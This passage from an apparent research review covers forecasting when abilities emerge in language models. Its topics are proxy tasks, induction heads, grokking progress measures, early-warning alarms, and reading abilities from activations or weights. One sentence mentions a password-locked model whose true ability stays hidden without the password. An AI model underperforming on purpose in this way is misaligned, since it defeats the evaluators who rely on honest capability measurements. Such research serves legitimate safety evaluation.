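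The early forecasts are better than they look, because three of the errors are ties. The two learning-rate schedules differed only late in training, so they gave identical scores at the first two checkpoints. After only a seventh of the training, the proxy tasks correctly ordered 10 of the 12 pairs with different data filtering for the small model and all 12 for the large one. But there were only three filtering methods to rank, so a random guess would get their order right one time in six.

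The method also did not predict how well the models would perform. Among the small models, a 1.4-point rise in the final proxy score went with a 2.0-point rise on T-Eval. Extending that line to the weakest 7-billion-parameter model gives a T-Eval score of about 28, but the model scored 56. The proxy tasks ranked the larger model higher but did not predict the jump, which is what a forecaster of emergent abilities would most want to know.

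*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes early performance on the 2024 paper's proxy tasks as a reliable predictor of larger models' abilities. The tool-use results don't support a claim that strong, because they rank training recipes within one model size.

### Other substitutes for the target task

Research on choosing training data suggests that substitutes can work for some decisions and fail for others. The 25 collections that Patel and colleagues ranked came from DataDecide, a set of models that Magnusson and colleagues (2025) built to test such choices. Magnusson and colleagues found that measures based on the probability of an answer could predict the ranking with 0.01 per cent of the larger model's compute. Koh and colleagues (2026) improved on this with rBridge, which measures how well a small model predicts a stronger model's written reasoning and gives more weight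 to tokens to which the stronger model assigned high probability.

Patel and colleagues developed metrics that ranked training data even better than rBridge did. They also tested rBridge on finished reasoning models from different families, where its rankings had a correlation of only 0.33 with the true ones, slightly worse than ordinary loss on web text. None of their own metrics was best for every purpose. Forecasters therefore need to test a substitute on the kind of decision it will inform, which is difficult if the target ability has never appeared.

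### How the two methods compare

| | Emergence law | Proxy tasks for tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Hundreds to thousands of examples of the task | Scores of many existing models on the proxy tasks and on the target |
| Access needed | Weights of several checkpoints, to fine-tune them | Early checkpoints to test, and eight small models trained to measure consistency |
| Forecast | The loss at which prompting starts to work | Which training recipe will do best |
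| Lead shown | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | A seventh of the way through training for data, near the end for schedules |
| Abilities tested | Exam questions, mathematics, common sense and grammar, plus an unchecked forecast for programming | Tool use after fine-tuning |

The proxy method takes fewer resources to apply once someone has chosen the tasks and weights, but it can't be used for an ability that no model has yet. A proxy task's alignment is its correlation with scores on the target task, so some models must already do well on the target. The method can therefore help a developer whose models lag behind others', but not one whose next model may be the first to have the ability. The emergence law doesn't have this limit if people can write the training examples, as the APPS forecast shows.

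Someone must name the ability before either method can begin. A developer could apply the emergence law to a long list of suspected abilities, but if each took 78 fine-tuning runs, as MMLU did, a list of 100 would take 7,800.

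## What changes inside a network when an ability appears, and can it be seen coming?

Fine-tuning and proxy tasks both rely on test scores. A developer who has a model's weights can also look inside the network during training for signs that an ability is forming while its test score is still flat. Researchers understand the mechanisms behind two simple abilities, continuing a repeated sequence and modular addition, well enough to check for such signs. In both cases, part of the mechanism forms before the ability appears, so a developer who knows which part to watch could in principle have some warning.

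### Induction heads

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks whose attention heads let each token draw on information from earlier tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that work together to continue repeated sequences. Suppose that each word in this input is one token:

*violet otter spoon lamp violet otter*

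The words form no sentence, so knowledge of English doesn't help to predict the next one. The two heads find it like this:

1. A head in an early layer, the previous-token head, adds to each token a record of the token before it. The position of "spoon" now holds the information that "otter" came just before.
2. At the final "otter", a head in a later layer searches for positions that hold a record of "otter". It finds "spoon".
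3. The later head copies "spoon" forward, which raises the probability that the model gives to "spoon" as the next token.

The later head is the induction head. The rule works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred in the training text. Implementing it normally takes at least two layers, because the later head depends on the earlier head's output.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how much a model gains from context, they compared its loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training in models of many sizes. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the right 50th. Induction heads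 formed during the same period. One-layer models never formed them and never gained much from context.

The change also shows up as a small bump in the training loss, where loss falls visibly faster than just before or after. Most abilities, such as arithmetic, affect too few tokens to be visible there, but copying affects many because text often repeats itself. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" once it had already appeared. They became worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" in the passage was followed by "Dursley". A copying mechanism would produce both changes.

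Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a head could look up the preceding token directly, without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then learned to use context too, and deeper models learned it sooner. When the researchers removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the benefit of context disappeared. The evidence for large models is weaker, because Olsson and colleagues had only 15 snapshots of each and did not remove heads from the full-size ones. Models might also learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together.

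An abrupt rise in a score can therefore reflect an abrupt change inside the network, and not only the scoring rule. This makes forecasting harder, because an internal measure may not change before the score does. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes small transformers that had to label an item using labelled examples in the input. It measures "induction strength", how much more attention a head gives to the right label than to the wrong one. Induction heads emerged at the same time as the loss collapsed, so watching them would have revealed the ability only as it appeared. The previous-token head is a better candidate for a warning, since the induction head depends on it.

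### Modular addition

In the second case, the network makes progress for a long time before the test score improves. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks of about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of arithmetic, such as division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96. They trained each network on half the table and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4.

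Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the hidden half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. Power and colleagues called this late, sudden generalisation "grokking". The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On one table, when the training set held between 25 and 30 per cent of the entries, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 per cent. On some other tables the networks only memorised, even with 95 per cent of the entries, and from the outside such networks look much like ones that are about to generalise.

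Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the wait. They took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network turns each number into an angle, as a clock does, and adds the angles. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $2\pi k a/113$. The network uses trigonometric identities to get from the angles of $a$ and $b$ to the angle of their sum, then scores every possible answer $c$ as

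$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where the sum runs over five "key frequencies", 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each. For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. If all the weights were 1, the right answer would score 5.

A single frequency wouldn't be enough to separate the right answer clearly from wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. But the other four waves mostly don't peak at that wrong answer, so its total over all five is only 1.4.

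To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the network's output. The loss rose considerably when they removed any of the five, and fell by 70 per cent when they removed all the others.

They then turned these checks into two progress measures, which they could calculate at any checkpoint:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the clock-like mechanism improves, even if memorised answers still spoil the network's actual output.
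- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums when the five key frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to rely on the mechanism instead of on memory.

| Phase | Epochs (passes through the data) | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
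| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The mechanism had therefore formed well before the test score jumped. The score jumped when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the mechanisms inside networks, cites a similar explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one. They used it to predict two further kinds of behaviour, which experiments confirmed.

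Forecasting this way has a serious problem, though, because both measures require the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by examining the finished network. They could therefore calculate the measures for earlier checkpoints only in hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as the usual way of deriving progress measures.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked two quantities that don't require knowing the frequencies. The first measures how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies. It rose sharply only during cleanup, too late to give much warning. The second, the sum of the squared weights, fell smoothly while the circuit was forming, but it doesn't indicate which ability will appear. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

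Modular addition may also be a poor guide to language models. In grokking, the network fits its training data first and generalises later. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* distinguishes this from abrupt learning, in which the training loss itself drops suddenly, as it does when induction heads form. The addition network shows that a model can progress steadily while its score stays flat, but abilities in language models may not have as long a period of hidden progress.

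### The same recipe, different dates

Knowing the mechanism still isn't enough to predict exactly when an ability will appear, because timing also depends on the random seed, as it did for the small models that learned to repeat a sequence. Those models came from Pythia, an open series with public checkpoints, and had 14 to 410 million parameters. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* also tested them on completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out who received something in a sentence about two people. Larger models learned these tasks earlier on average.

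In the runs examined, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. Probability is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump. But for most of training the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and a rise spread over several hundred steps would look just as sudden.

To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. Each attention head has a pattern, which is how much it draws on each earlier token. The researchers ran the earlier checkpoint with one head's pattern replaced by the same head's pattern from the later checkpoint, and repeated this for every head. When they replaced the patterns of the 16 heads that had helped most, the earlier checkpoint could do most of what the later one could. For string repetition, these heads included one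 that attended to the previous token and one that copied, much as Olsson and colleagues had described.

This is good evidence that the attention patterns were the last thing the model lacked. But the patterns came from a model that already had the ability, so the experiment isn't a forecasting method. The researchers also tested each task on a single prompt, because different prompts for the same task began to work at different times. When they compared several copying prompts on the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of important heads overlapped by 23 per cent on average, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. The prompts therefore rely on some of the same heads, but many differ.

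The researchers suggest that the timing is random because a head has to find a sparse pattern, a few useful tokens among many useless ones, and gets little feedback until it does. They tested this with artificial tasks in which they knew the right pattern. In one, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The longer the rows, the longer the loss stayed flat, and with rows of 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right cells, the flat stretch shrank to about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

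Adding heads also helped, perhaps because each head can learn the pattern independently. If $H$ heads each had the same small chance $q$ of learning it at any step, the average wait would be about $1/(Hq)$ steps. Doubling the heads would halve the average, but the standard deviation across runs would still be about as large as the average. That would fit the Pythia results, in which size shifts when the ability typically appears but doesn't determine when it appears in any one run.

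The study builds on *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, in which repeated runs of small models split into successes and failures. On the addition task, successful runs first appeared abruptly when the networks had three layers, or two heads per layer, but most runs succeeded only in larger networks. A developer who trains one model per size will probably take the larger size as the threshold and conclude that smaller models can't learn the task.

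The chance of success also rose with the amount of relevant training data. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the data, nearly all of the retrained copies of a half-billion-parameter model failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 per cent the copies split into two groups, and above 20 per cent all 80 scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 10 per cent was enough for all 80 copies to do so.

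So before training begins, a forecast for such an ability should be a probability. Knowing the training settings narrows the forecast somewhat. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that batch size (how much text the model processes per step), context length and the rate at which word pairs repeat all shift the point at which induction heads form. But a formula based on settings predicts the same point for every random seed, so predicting when they will form in a particular run requires looking at that run.

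### Forecasting one run at a time

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to forecast when induction would appear. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds on an artificial language in which passages repeat at varying distances. Howe counted a model as having the ability once repetition improved its predictions by at least 2 nats, roughly a sevenfold rise in probability, on two tests in a row. The warning signal was a first-layer head whose previous-token score, which measures how strongly it attends to the token just before, had reached 0.10.

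The ability appeared between step 5,650 and step 7,400, depending on the seed. The runs acquired it in almost the same order as their alarms went off, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning came 975 steps ahead. Howe calls this about 15 per cent of training, but it is more exactly 13 to 17 per cent of the time each run took to acquire the ability.

An alarm based on the training loss reached the same correlation, even though it gave a median warning of only 50 steps and sometimes went off after the event. An alarm can therefore have a high correlation even if it only detects the change as it happens, and Howe argues that researchers should always report the lead time with the correlation. The models' slight early improvement at copying was no help, with a correlation of −0.03.

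Howe used half of the runs to measure how much the gap between alarm and ability varied, and set an interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. In all 15 of the other runs, the ability appeared within that interval. This is an impressive result, but the ability's timing didn't vary much to begin with. Someone who knew only the range for this configuration could have predicted its midpoint, step 6,525, before a new run started and probably been off by no more than about 875 steps. The precursor narrowed the range from 1,750 steps to 300.

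An alarm is useful only if it stays silent when the ability isn't coming. To test this, Howe trained 15 further networks that could not acquire it. Ten saw text without any repetition, and five had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new configurations:

| Test | What changed | Runs inside the forecast interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
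| Held-out runs | Only the seed | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

### The trap language and the corrected rule

The alarm had stayed silent partly because the first languages were simple. In them, a previous-token head was useful only when a passage was repeating, because otherwise the current token was enough to predict the next one. Howe then built a "trap" language in which the token before the current one also affected what came next, so the head could improve prediction even in networks that could never learn to copy. Howe blocked the copying ability in 10 runs, and the alarm went off in all of them.

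The corrected rule raises an alarm only when the same test finds both the previous-token head and some measurable improvement at copying. Either signal can mislead by itself, since the head formed in every blocked run and the partial improvement gave a premature signal in 2 of the 10 normal runs. Together they gave no false alarms on 10 blocked runs in each kind of language. In the trap language, they also put the ten normal runs in the correct order, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. Howe had specified the rule before running the test. It worked because Howe knew what the head was for, and raising the threshold of the original alarm might not have helped.

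The fixed gap of 975 steps failed as well. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. What stayed roughly constant was the proportion. Across 80 runs, the alarm came after about 84 per cent of the time it took the ability to appear. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with

$$t_{\text{ability}} \approx 1.19\, t_{\text{alarm}}$$

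and an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. An alarm at step 5,000 would mean that the ability should appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800, most likely near 5,950. In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, all five runs fell inside the interval and there were no false alarms.

The new rule is more general but much less precise. For the original 30 runs, its interval would be roughly 1,200 to 1,600 steps wide, which is little better than the 1,750-step range across seeds. Five successes are also weak evidence, because a rule that was right for only 55 per cent of runs would still be right five times out of five about one time in twenty.

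All of this comes from a single-author preprint about one ability in very small networks, trained on one consumer graphics card. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository before collecting the data, which is better practice than in most work on early warnings, though no third party held the record. Howe also reports the failures at length, including four times when a result met Howe's own criteria for abandoning an idea. That makes the positive results easier to believe, but they need independent replication.

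### Signals in larger models

Howe also checked the order of events in models of up to about a billion parameters that others had trained. In five Pythia models and in two generations of OLMo, an open series from the Allen Institute for AI, the previous-token head formed before the model could copy. In one OLMo-2 checkpoint, after a billion tokens, the head was present but repetition didn't yet improve the model's predictions at all. By the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion tokens, the model could copy.

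These models support the order but can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs. All five Pythia models gained the ability by the checkpoint at about 2.1 billion tokens, which Howe takes to suggest that training settings determine when the ability appears. But the public checkpoints in that stretch skip from step 512 to step 1,000, so they wouldn't show differences in timing smaller than that gap. By 67 billion tokens, the smallest Pythia model Howe tested had lost part of the ability, and its induction score had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36, so a developer would have to keep monitoring an ability after it appears.

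A measure that didn't depend on knowing the circuit would be far more useful for large models, and researchers have proposed several. Howe cites Hoogland and colleagues, who used the local learning coefficient to divide a transformer's training into stages, but identified the stages only after they had occurred. The coefficient describes the shape of the loss landscape, roughly how much the weights can change without raising the loss. Notsawo and colleagues used early oscillations in the loss to predict whether a network would grok, but not when. Hennick and Corlouer derived warning signs from the spectrum of a matrix that summarises the network's state. According to Howe, the two researchers didn't report lead times or false-alarm rates.

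Howe's results with such measures are discouraging. In a separate set of 466 grokking runs, a spectral signal that required no labelled data gave 34,200 steps of warning at first. On new runs it produced false alarms, and it turned out to reflect mainly whether Howe had interfered with the training. The overall size of the weights, which is closely related to the quantity that fell smoothly in Nanda and colleagues' network, also predicted the timing in ordinary runs. But when Howe held it at a level where ordinary runs never generalise, some networks generalised anyway and the median warning dropped to zero. A general measure may track something that only tends to accompany progress, and so fail when a developer changes the training method.

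Researchers could also train probes, small classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, on successive checkpoints. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, mentions their use for tracking how a model's representations of different languages align during pre-training. A rising probe signal doesn't necessarily mean that an ability is near, because the model may hold the information without using it. Kendiukhov also describes research in which models storing new facts during continued pre-training first form a rough, inefficient circuit, then refine it while keeping its structure. A developer could in principle watch for the rough circuit, but finding it is still slow, and the review doesn't report anyone using this method to forecast when an ability will appear.

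### What a frontier developer would need

Nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that worry developers. An ability such as writing exploits probably relies on many circuits, and it isn't clear which would form last. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one circuit in a one-layer network. They suggest that researchers will have to automate the analysis or find measures that work for any task.

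A frontier developer also trains its largest model only once, so it can't calibrate an interval using runs with different seeds. Howe recommends building a library of runs in which an ability can't form, by removing the training text that it depends on. That is easy for repetition in an artificial language, but would be very hard for an ability that a model might pick up from text all over the Web. Smaller models could supply both the runs with different seeds and the runs without the ability, but these would help only if the precursor and the 84 per cent figure carry over to the large model. Howe has no tested explanation for that figure and warns that it may depend on the architecture or the ability.

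How far ahead a warning comes also matters. In large models, induction heads form within the first 1 or 2 per cent of training, so a warning that came 84 per cent of the way there would precede them by less than half a per cent of the run. If the same proportion held for later abilities, their warnings would come further ahead. For an ability due on the last day of a 90-day run, the warning would come on day 76, and Howe's interval would run from day 84 to day 103. The developer would have a week or two to prepare tests, but wouldn't know whether the ability would appear before the run ended.

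## Can a finished model's abilities be read from its activations or weights?

Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a trained network's weights and architecture together fully specify its behaviour on every input. A latent ability must therefore be in the weights, but researchers have no general way to find it without running the model. They do better at narrower predictions, such as whether a model will get a particular question right or how accurate a small network is overall. In November 2026, several groups tested whether a language model can read another network's weights as text and report what that network does.

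### Predicting success before the answer

To predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, a tester can train a probe on the activations that the model computes while reading it. The tester runs the model on a large set of questions and saves the hidden state at the last token of each one. This is the list of numbers, often thousands long, that one layer passes to the next. The model then writes its answers and the tester marks them. If $h$ is the hidden state, a simple probe is

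$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the tester fits $w$ and $b$ to the marked answers. For a new question, the probe gives its forecast before the model has written a word.

This works only if the hidden state already differs between questions the model will get right and questions it will get wrong. DeChant and colleagues found such a difference in image networks in 2019. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020) reports that DeChant's group could tell from the activations for a single image whether the network would misclassify it.

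A probe's accuracy can be misleading. If a model gets 80 per cent of questions right, a probe that always predicts success is right 80 per cent of the time. Testers can avoid this by measuring how often the probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, which is 50 per cent for a probe that guesses. But a probe can do well on this measure just by recognising the topic. Suppose half the questions are about geography, where the model gets 95 per cent right, and half are chess problems, where it gets 30 per cent right. A probe that recognises only the topic would score about 85 per cent. On a test with only geography questions, the same probe would score 50 per cent. A tester who wants to use a probe on new tasks therefore has to check it on tasks outside its training set.

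Unterthiner and colleagues found a similar weakness in a study of whole networks. In that 2019 study, Jiang and colleagues used activations to predict the gap between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data. They trained three copies of each configuration from different random seeds, but did not keep the copies together when splitting the networks into training and test sets. The variance of the gap was about a hundred times smaller among copies than among networks in general, so a predictor could do well by matching a test network to a near-copy in its training set.

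Even a perfect success probe would not discover unknown abilities, because someone still has to write the questions. The probe also needs examples of both success and failure. If a model fails every problem of some kind, the probe can learn only that such problems end in failure. The training labels also record only how the model performed under one prompt. For instance, a probe trained on the answers a password-locked model gives without the password would predict the model's low score well but its underlying ability poorly.

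### Accuracy from simple weight statistics

Researchers can estimate a small network's accuracy from its weights alone, without testing it. Unterthiner and colleagues trained about 120,000 image networks, nearly 30,000 on each of four datasets: handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers, and the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Every network had the same four-layer design with 4,970 weights, but the networks differed in training settings such as the learning rate, the starting weights and the share of the training images used. Each combination of settings got only one random seed, which avoided near-copies.

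For each dataset, the researchers used 15,000 networks to train predictors of test accuracy and kept the rest for a final check. They gave the predictors either the raw weights or seven statistics: the mean, the variance, and five percentiles from the smallest value to the largest. They calculated these statistics either once for the whole network or separately for each layer's weights and biases. With four layers, the second method gives $4 \times 2 \times 7 = 56$ numbers.

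They scored the predictions by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (a_k - \hat a_k)^2}{\sum_k (a_k - \bar a)^2}$$

where $a_k$ is the accuracy of network $k$, $\hat a_k$ is the prediction, and $\bar a$ is the average accuracy. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. These were the results for CIFAR-10, with a linear predictor and with one that combines many small decision trees:

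| Input to the predictor | Linear | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,970 weights | 0.662 | 0.970 |
| Weights of the last layer only | 0.707 | 0.969 |
| 7 statistics of the whole network | 0.186 | 0.914 |
| 56 statistics, by layer | 0.727 | 0.984 |

If the networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 12 points, an $R^2$ of 0.984 would mean a typical error of about 1.5 points. Predictions from the 56 statistics were slightly better than predictions from the full set of weights, so predicting accuracy did not require working out what any network computes.

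The task was easier than it sounds, though. The most common accuracy on CIFAR-10 was around 10 per cent, which is chance, so a predictor could explain a lot of the variation by separating networks that had learned something from those that hadn't. Weights also carry traces of the training settings, which Eilertsen and colleagues predicted from weights in 2020, so a predictor may partly be detecting a bad learning rate.

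Unterthiner and colleagues report that their predictors could also rank networks trained on a dataset that wasn't used to train the predictor. Predictors trained on the tiny networks ranked ResNets, a much larger kind of image network, "fairly well". These results suggest that well-trained networks have something in common across datasets and architectures. But a ranking doesn't give the accuracy of any one network. The researchers also expected that testing a network on some held-out images would predict its accuracy very well. They used weights because they wanted to understand training.

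This would be hard to turn into a test for an ability such as arithmetic. A predictor would need thousands of models with known arithmetic scores, including some that can do arithmetic. If no model has yet shown an ability, there are no known examples of capable models to include.

### The spectrum of a weight matrix

WeightWatcher, a tool that Martin, Peng and Mahoney described in 2021, needs neither data nor a collection of networks with known scores. It examines each layer's weight matrix $W$ through the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of

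$$X = \frac{1}{N} W^{\mathsf T} W$$

where $N$ is the larger dimension of the matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the layer amplifies signals in one direction. In a matrix of random numbers, the eigenvalues all lie within a limited range. Training usually produces some much larger ones, and WeightWatcher fits a power law to this upper tail:

$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\rho(\lambda)$ is the density of eigenvalues of size $\lambda$. A low $\alpha$ means very large eigenvalues are fairly common. With $\alpha = 2$, a tenth of the eigenvalues in the tail are more than ten times the value where the tail starts, while with $\alpha = 4$ only one in a thousand are. Models with a lower $\alpha$, averaged over their layers, tend to perform better on new data, which Martin and colleagues interpret as a sign that the layers have learned more structure.

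Unterthiner and colleagues describe such statistics as correlating well with the performance of leading vision and language models. This makes them useful for comparing related models when the test data are unavailable, but they measure only general quality. Two language models could have the same average $\alpha$ even if only one of them can write exploits.

### A language model as the reader

Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to learn much more from weights. In November 2026 they published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, which they class as a blog post, according to *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026). They printed the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, what each network did. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, Astra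 had no special training for this.

Other researchers repeated the experiments within days. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), at the Alan Turing Institute, used both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, used Opus 5.5 on newly trained networks and wrote the grading rules before each experiment. The table compares the original results, as Kundu lists them, with the later ones.

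| What the model had to identify | Original, with Astra | Later runs |
|---|---|---|
| Which game each of 4 networks plays | 4 of 4 | Goworek and colleagues: 12 of 12 for each model |
| Which shape each of 3 image generators draws | 3 of 3 | Goworek and colleagues: 9 of 9 for Astra, 8 of 9 for Opus 5.5 |
| Training language of 3 small text models | 6 of 6 | Kundu: Opus 5.5 answered "English" in all 15 runs |
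| Which of two language models is sycophantic, from weights alone | 0 of 4 | Kundu: 6 of 6 for Opus 5.5 |
| The same, with attention patterns | 3 of 3 pairs | |

The game networks had about 17,000 weights each. When Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' performance fell to chance, so they had been getting information from the weights. Kundu also included 10 untrained networks, and Opus 5.5 recognised all of them as untrained.

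Opus 5.5 was less successful at identifying a network's training data. The three text models were trained on Python code, English, and Japanese written in Latin letters, respectively, but Opus 5.5 classified all three as English. In all 15 runs, however, it found the attention head that copies earlier text. Kundu concludes that the model can read structure that it recognises or can construct, such as an attention circuit, but defaults to a common answer when asked about training data.

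Nobody seems to have foreseen that models would be able to read weights. Goworek and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mostly guessed, answering "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 got 28 of 29 networks right. They suspect that the improvement was a side effect of further training on skills such as coding, since outside researchers reported it before the developers did. Models could also write a good game strategy as a Python program about a generation before they could write it directly as weights. The programs might have served as an early sign if someone had thought to look for weight-writing.

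One successful reading is weak evidence of reliability. Willison reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, could interpret weights too. When Goworek and colleagues gave it the game networks, it named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts (38%), compared with 17 of 116 (15%) on shuffled weights. The model got some information from the weights, but it was wrong more often than right.

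### Reading the layout but missing the rules

A person could name a network's game without understanding the network. Every game network took a ten-by-ten grid as input, with labelled channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If no object ever appears in a cell during training, that cell's weights get no gradient and stay at their small starting values. The first layer therefore becomes a rough map of where each kind of object has been. Sean Goedecke, a blogger, showed that a few lines of code can turn these weights into a heatmap, where a person can pick out Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze.

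Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games to test whether Astra could identify more than the map. Astra did well on the layout. In a Whac-A-Mole game, it found the nine holes in a three-by-three grid and named the game in all three runs. An earlier network, trained much less, used only six of the holes, and Astra identified exactly those six.

Astra mostly missed the rules. In one game, the player whacks a mole by choosing the action that otherwise does nothing, but Astra described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another, an asteroid has to hit a spaceship while dodging its bullets. Astra correctly described an object descending past moving hazards to a target in the bottom row, but it never identified the target as the source of the hazards, and it called the game Frogger each time.

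The one better result came from the last game, in which the player can't leave the middle row and "up" and "down" fire shots. In only one of three runs, Astra inferred, with 64 per cent confidence, that these actions must fire at targets above and below, because they had strong weights although the player never moved vertically. This is real reasoning about what a network does, but Astra didn't notice in any of the runs that a missed shot wraps around the screen and can hit the player.

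Networks that a model has written are much easier to read. Astra wrote a Breakout network with 20,486 weights, only 815 of them nonzero. Goworek and colleagues gave this network to Astra and Opus 5.5 in separate sessions. The models could use Python for analysis but were told not to run the network. Each translated it into a program that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra had designed the network as a set of rules, with units that predict where the ball will land, so there was a program to recover. A conventionally trained network for the same game uses nearly all its weights, and most of them are tiny, so success at reading written networks is little evidence that models can read trained ones.

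Size also matters, because large language models have billions of weights. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites work by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, reliably read networks with 353 weights but did worse on those with 3,457.

A further test asked whether language models find anything that a simple formula would miss. *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) used eleven networks that predict properties of materials, each with an input that leaked the answer during training. The language models had to find the leaked input among 51 and silence it by editing the weights. The study compared them with a statistic that multiplies the weight matrices together and picks the input $j$ with the largest value of

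$$g_j = \left|\,(w_3 W_2 W_1)_j\,\right|$$

This estimates how strongly each input influences the output, ignoring the network's non-linear steps. It found the leak in six of the eleven networks.

The language models succeeded on the networks that predict heat capacity, where the statistic also worked, but failed on those that predict bulk modulus (resistance to compression), where a legitimate input dominated the first layer. The two strongest models wrongly silenced that input, usually with stated confidence above 80 per cent. Across all eleven networks, average test $R^2$ fell from 0.35 to 0.21 after edits by Fable, one of Anthropic's models, and to 0.14 after edits by Opus. Correct repairs would have raised it to 0.57. The researchers found no case in which a model extracted information from trained weights that a simple statistic had missed.

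### Satellite images read as animals

An LLM's knowledge of famous datasets can also make it seem to read more from a network's weights than it does. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. The model had no tools, and the prompts did not name the dataset or its classes, whereas Takehi and colleagues had labelled the meaning of each input channel in the game networks.

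Opus 5.5 recognised CIFAR-10 from two networks trained on it, with 90 and 92 per cent confidence. It found a real pattern in the last layer, where the weights for outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 differ from the rest. In CIFAR-10's standard order, these outputs are the vehicles and the others are animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which didn't change the network's accuracy. Opus 5.5 found the group at its new position, but still claimed that it matched the standard order. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted, for example taking automobile and truck for deer and horse. If it had traced visual features through the network, it wouldn't have needed the standard order to identify the classes.

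When Ahmed shuffled the values within each layer, Opus 5.5 correctly reported that the split between vehicles and animals was missing, but it did not detect the shuffling. Its best guess was still CIFAR-10, though its confidence fell to 45 per cent.

Opus 5.5 gave stranger answers for networks trained on less familiar datasets. It identified a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs. It correctly found a feature that responds to dark green and favours output 4, but it labelled that output "frog" when the class was trees. It also identified three networks trained on photographs of fast food as CIFAR-10 classifiers, and in one of those sessions it wrote that its choice "rests on how common it is, not on the weights".

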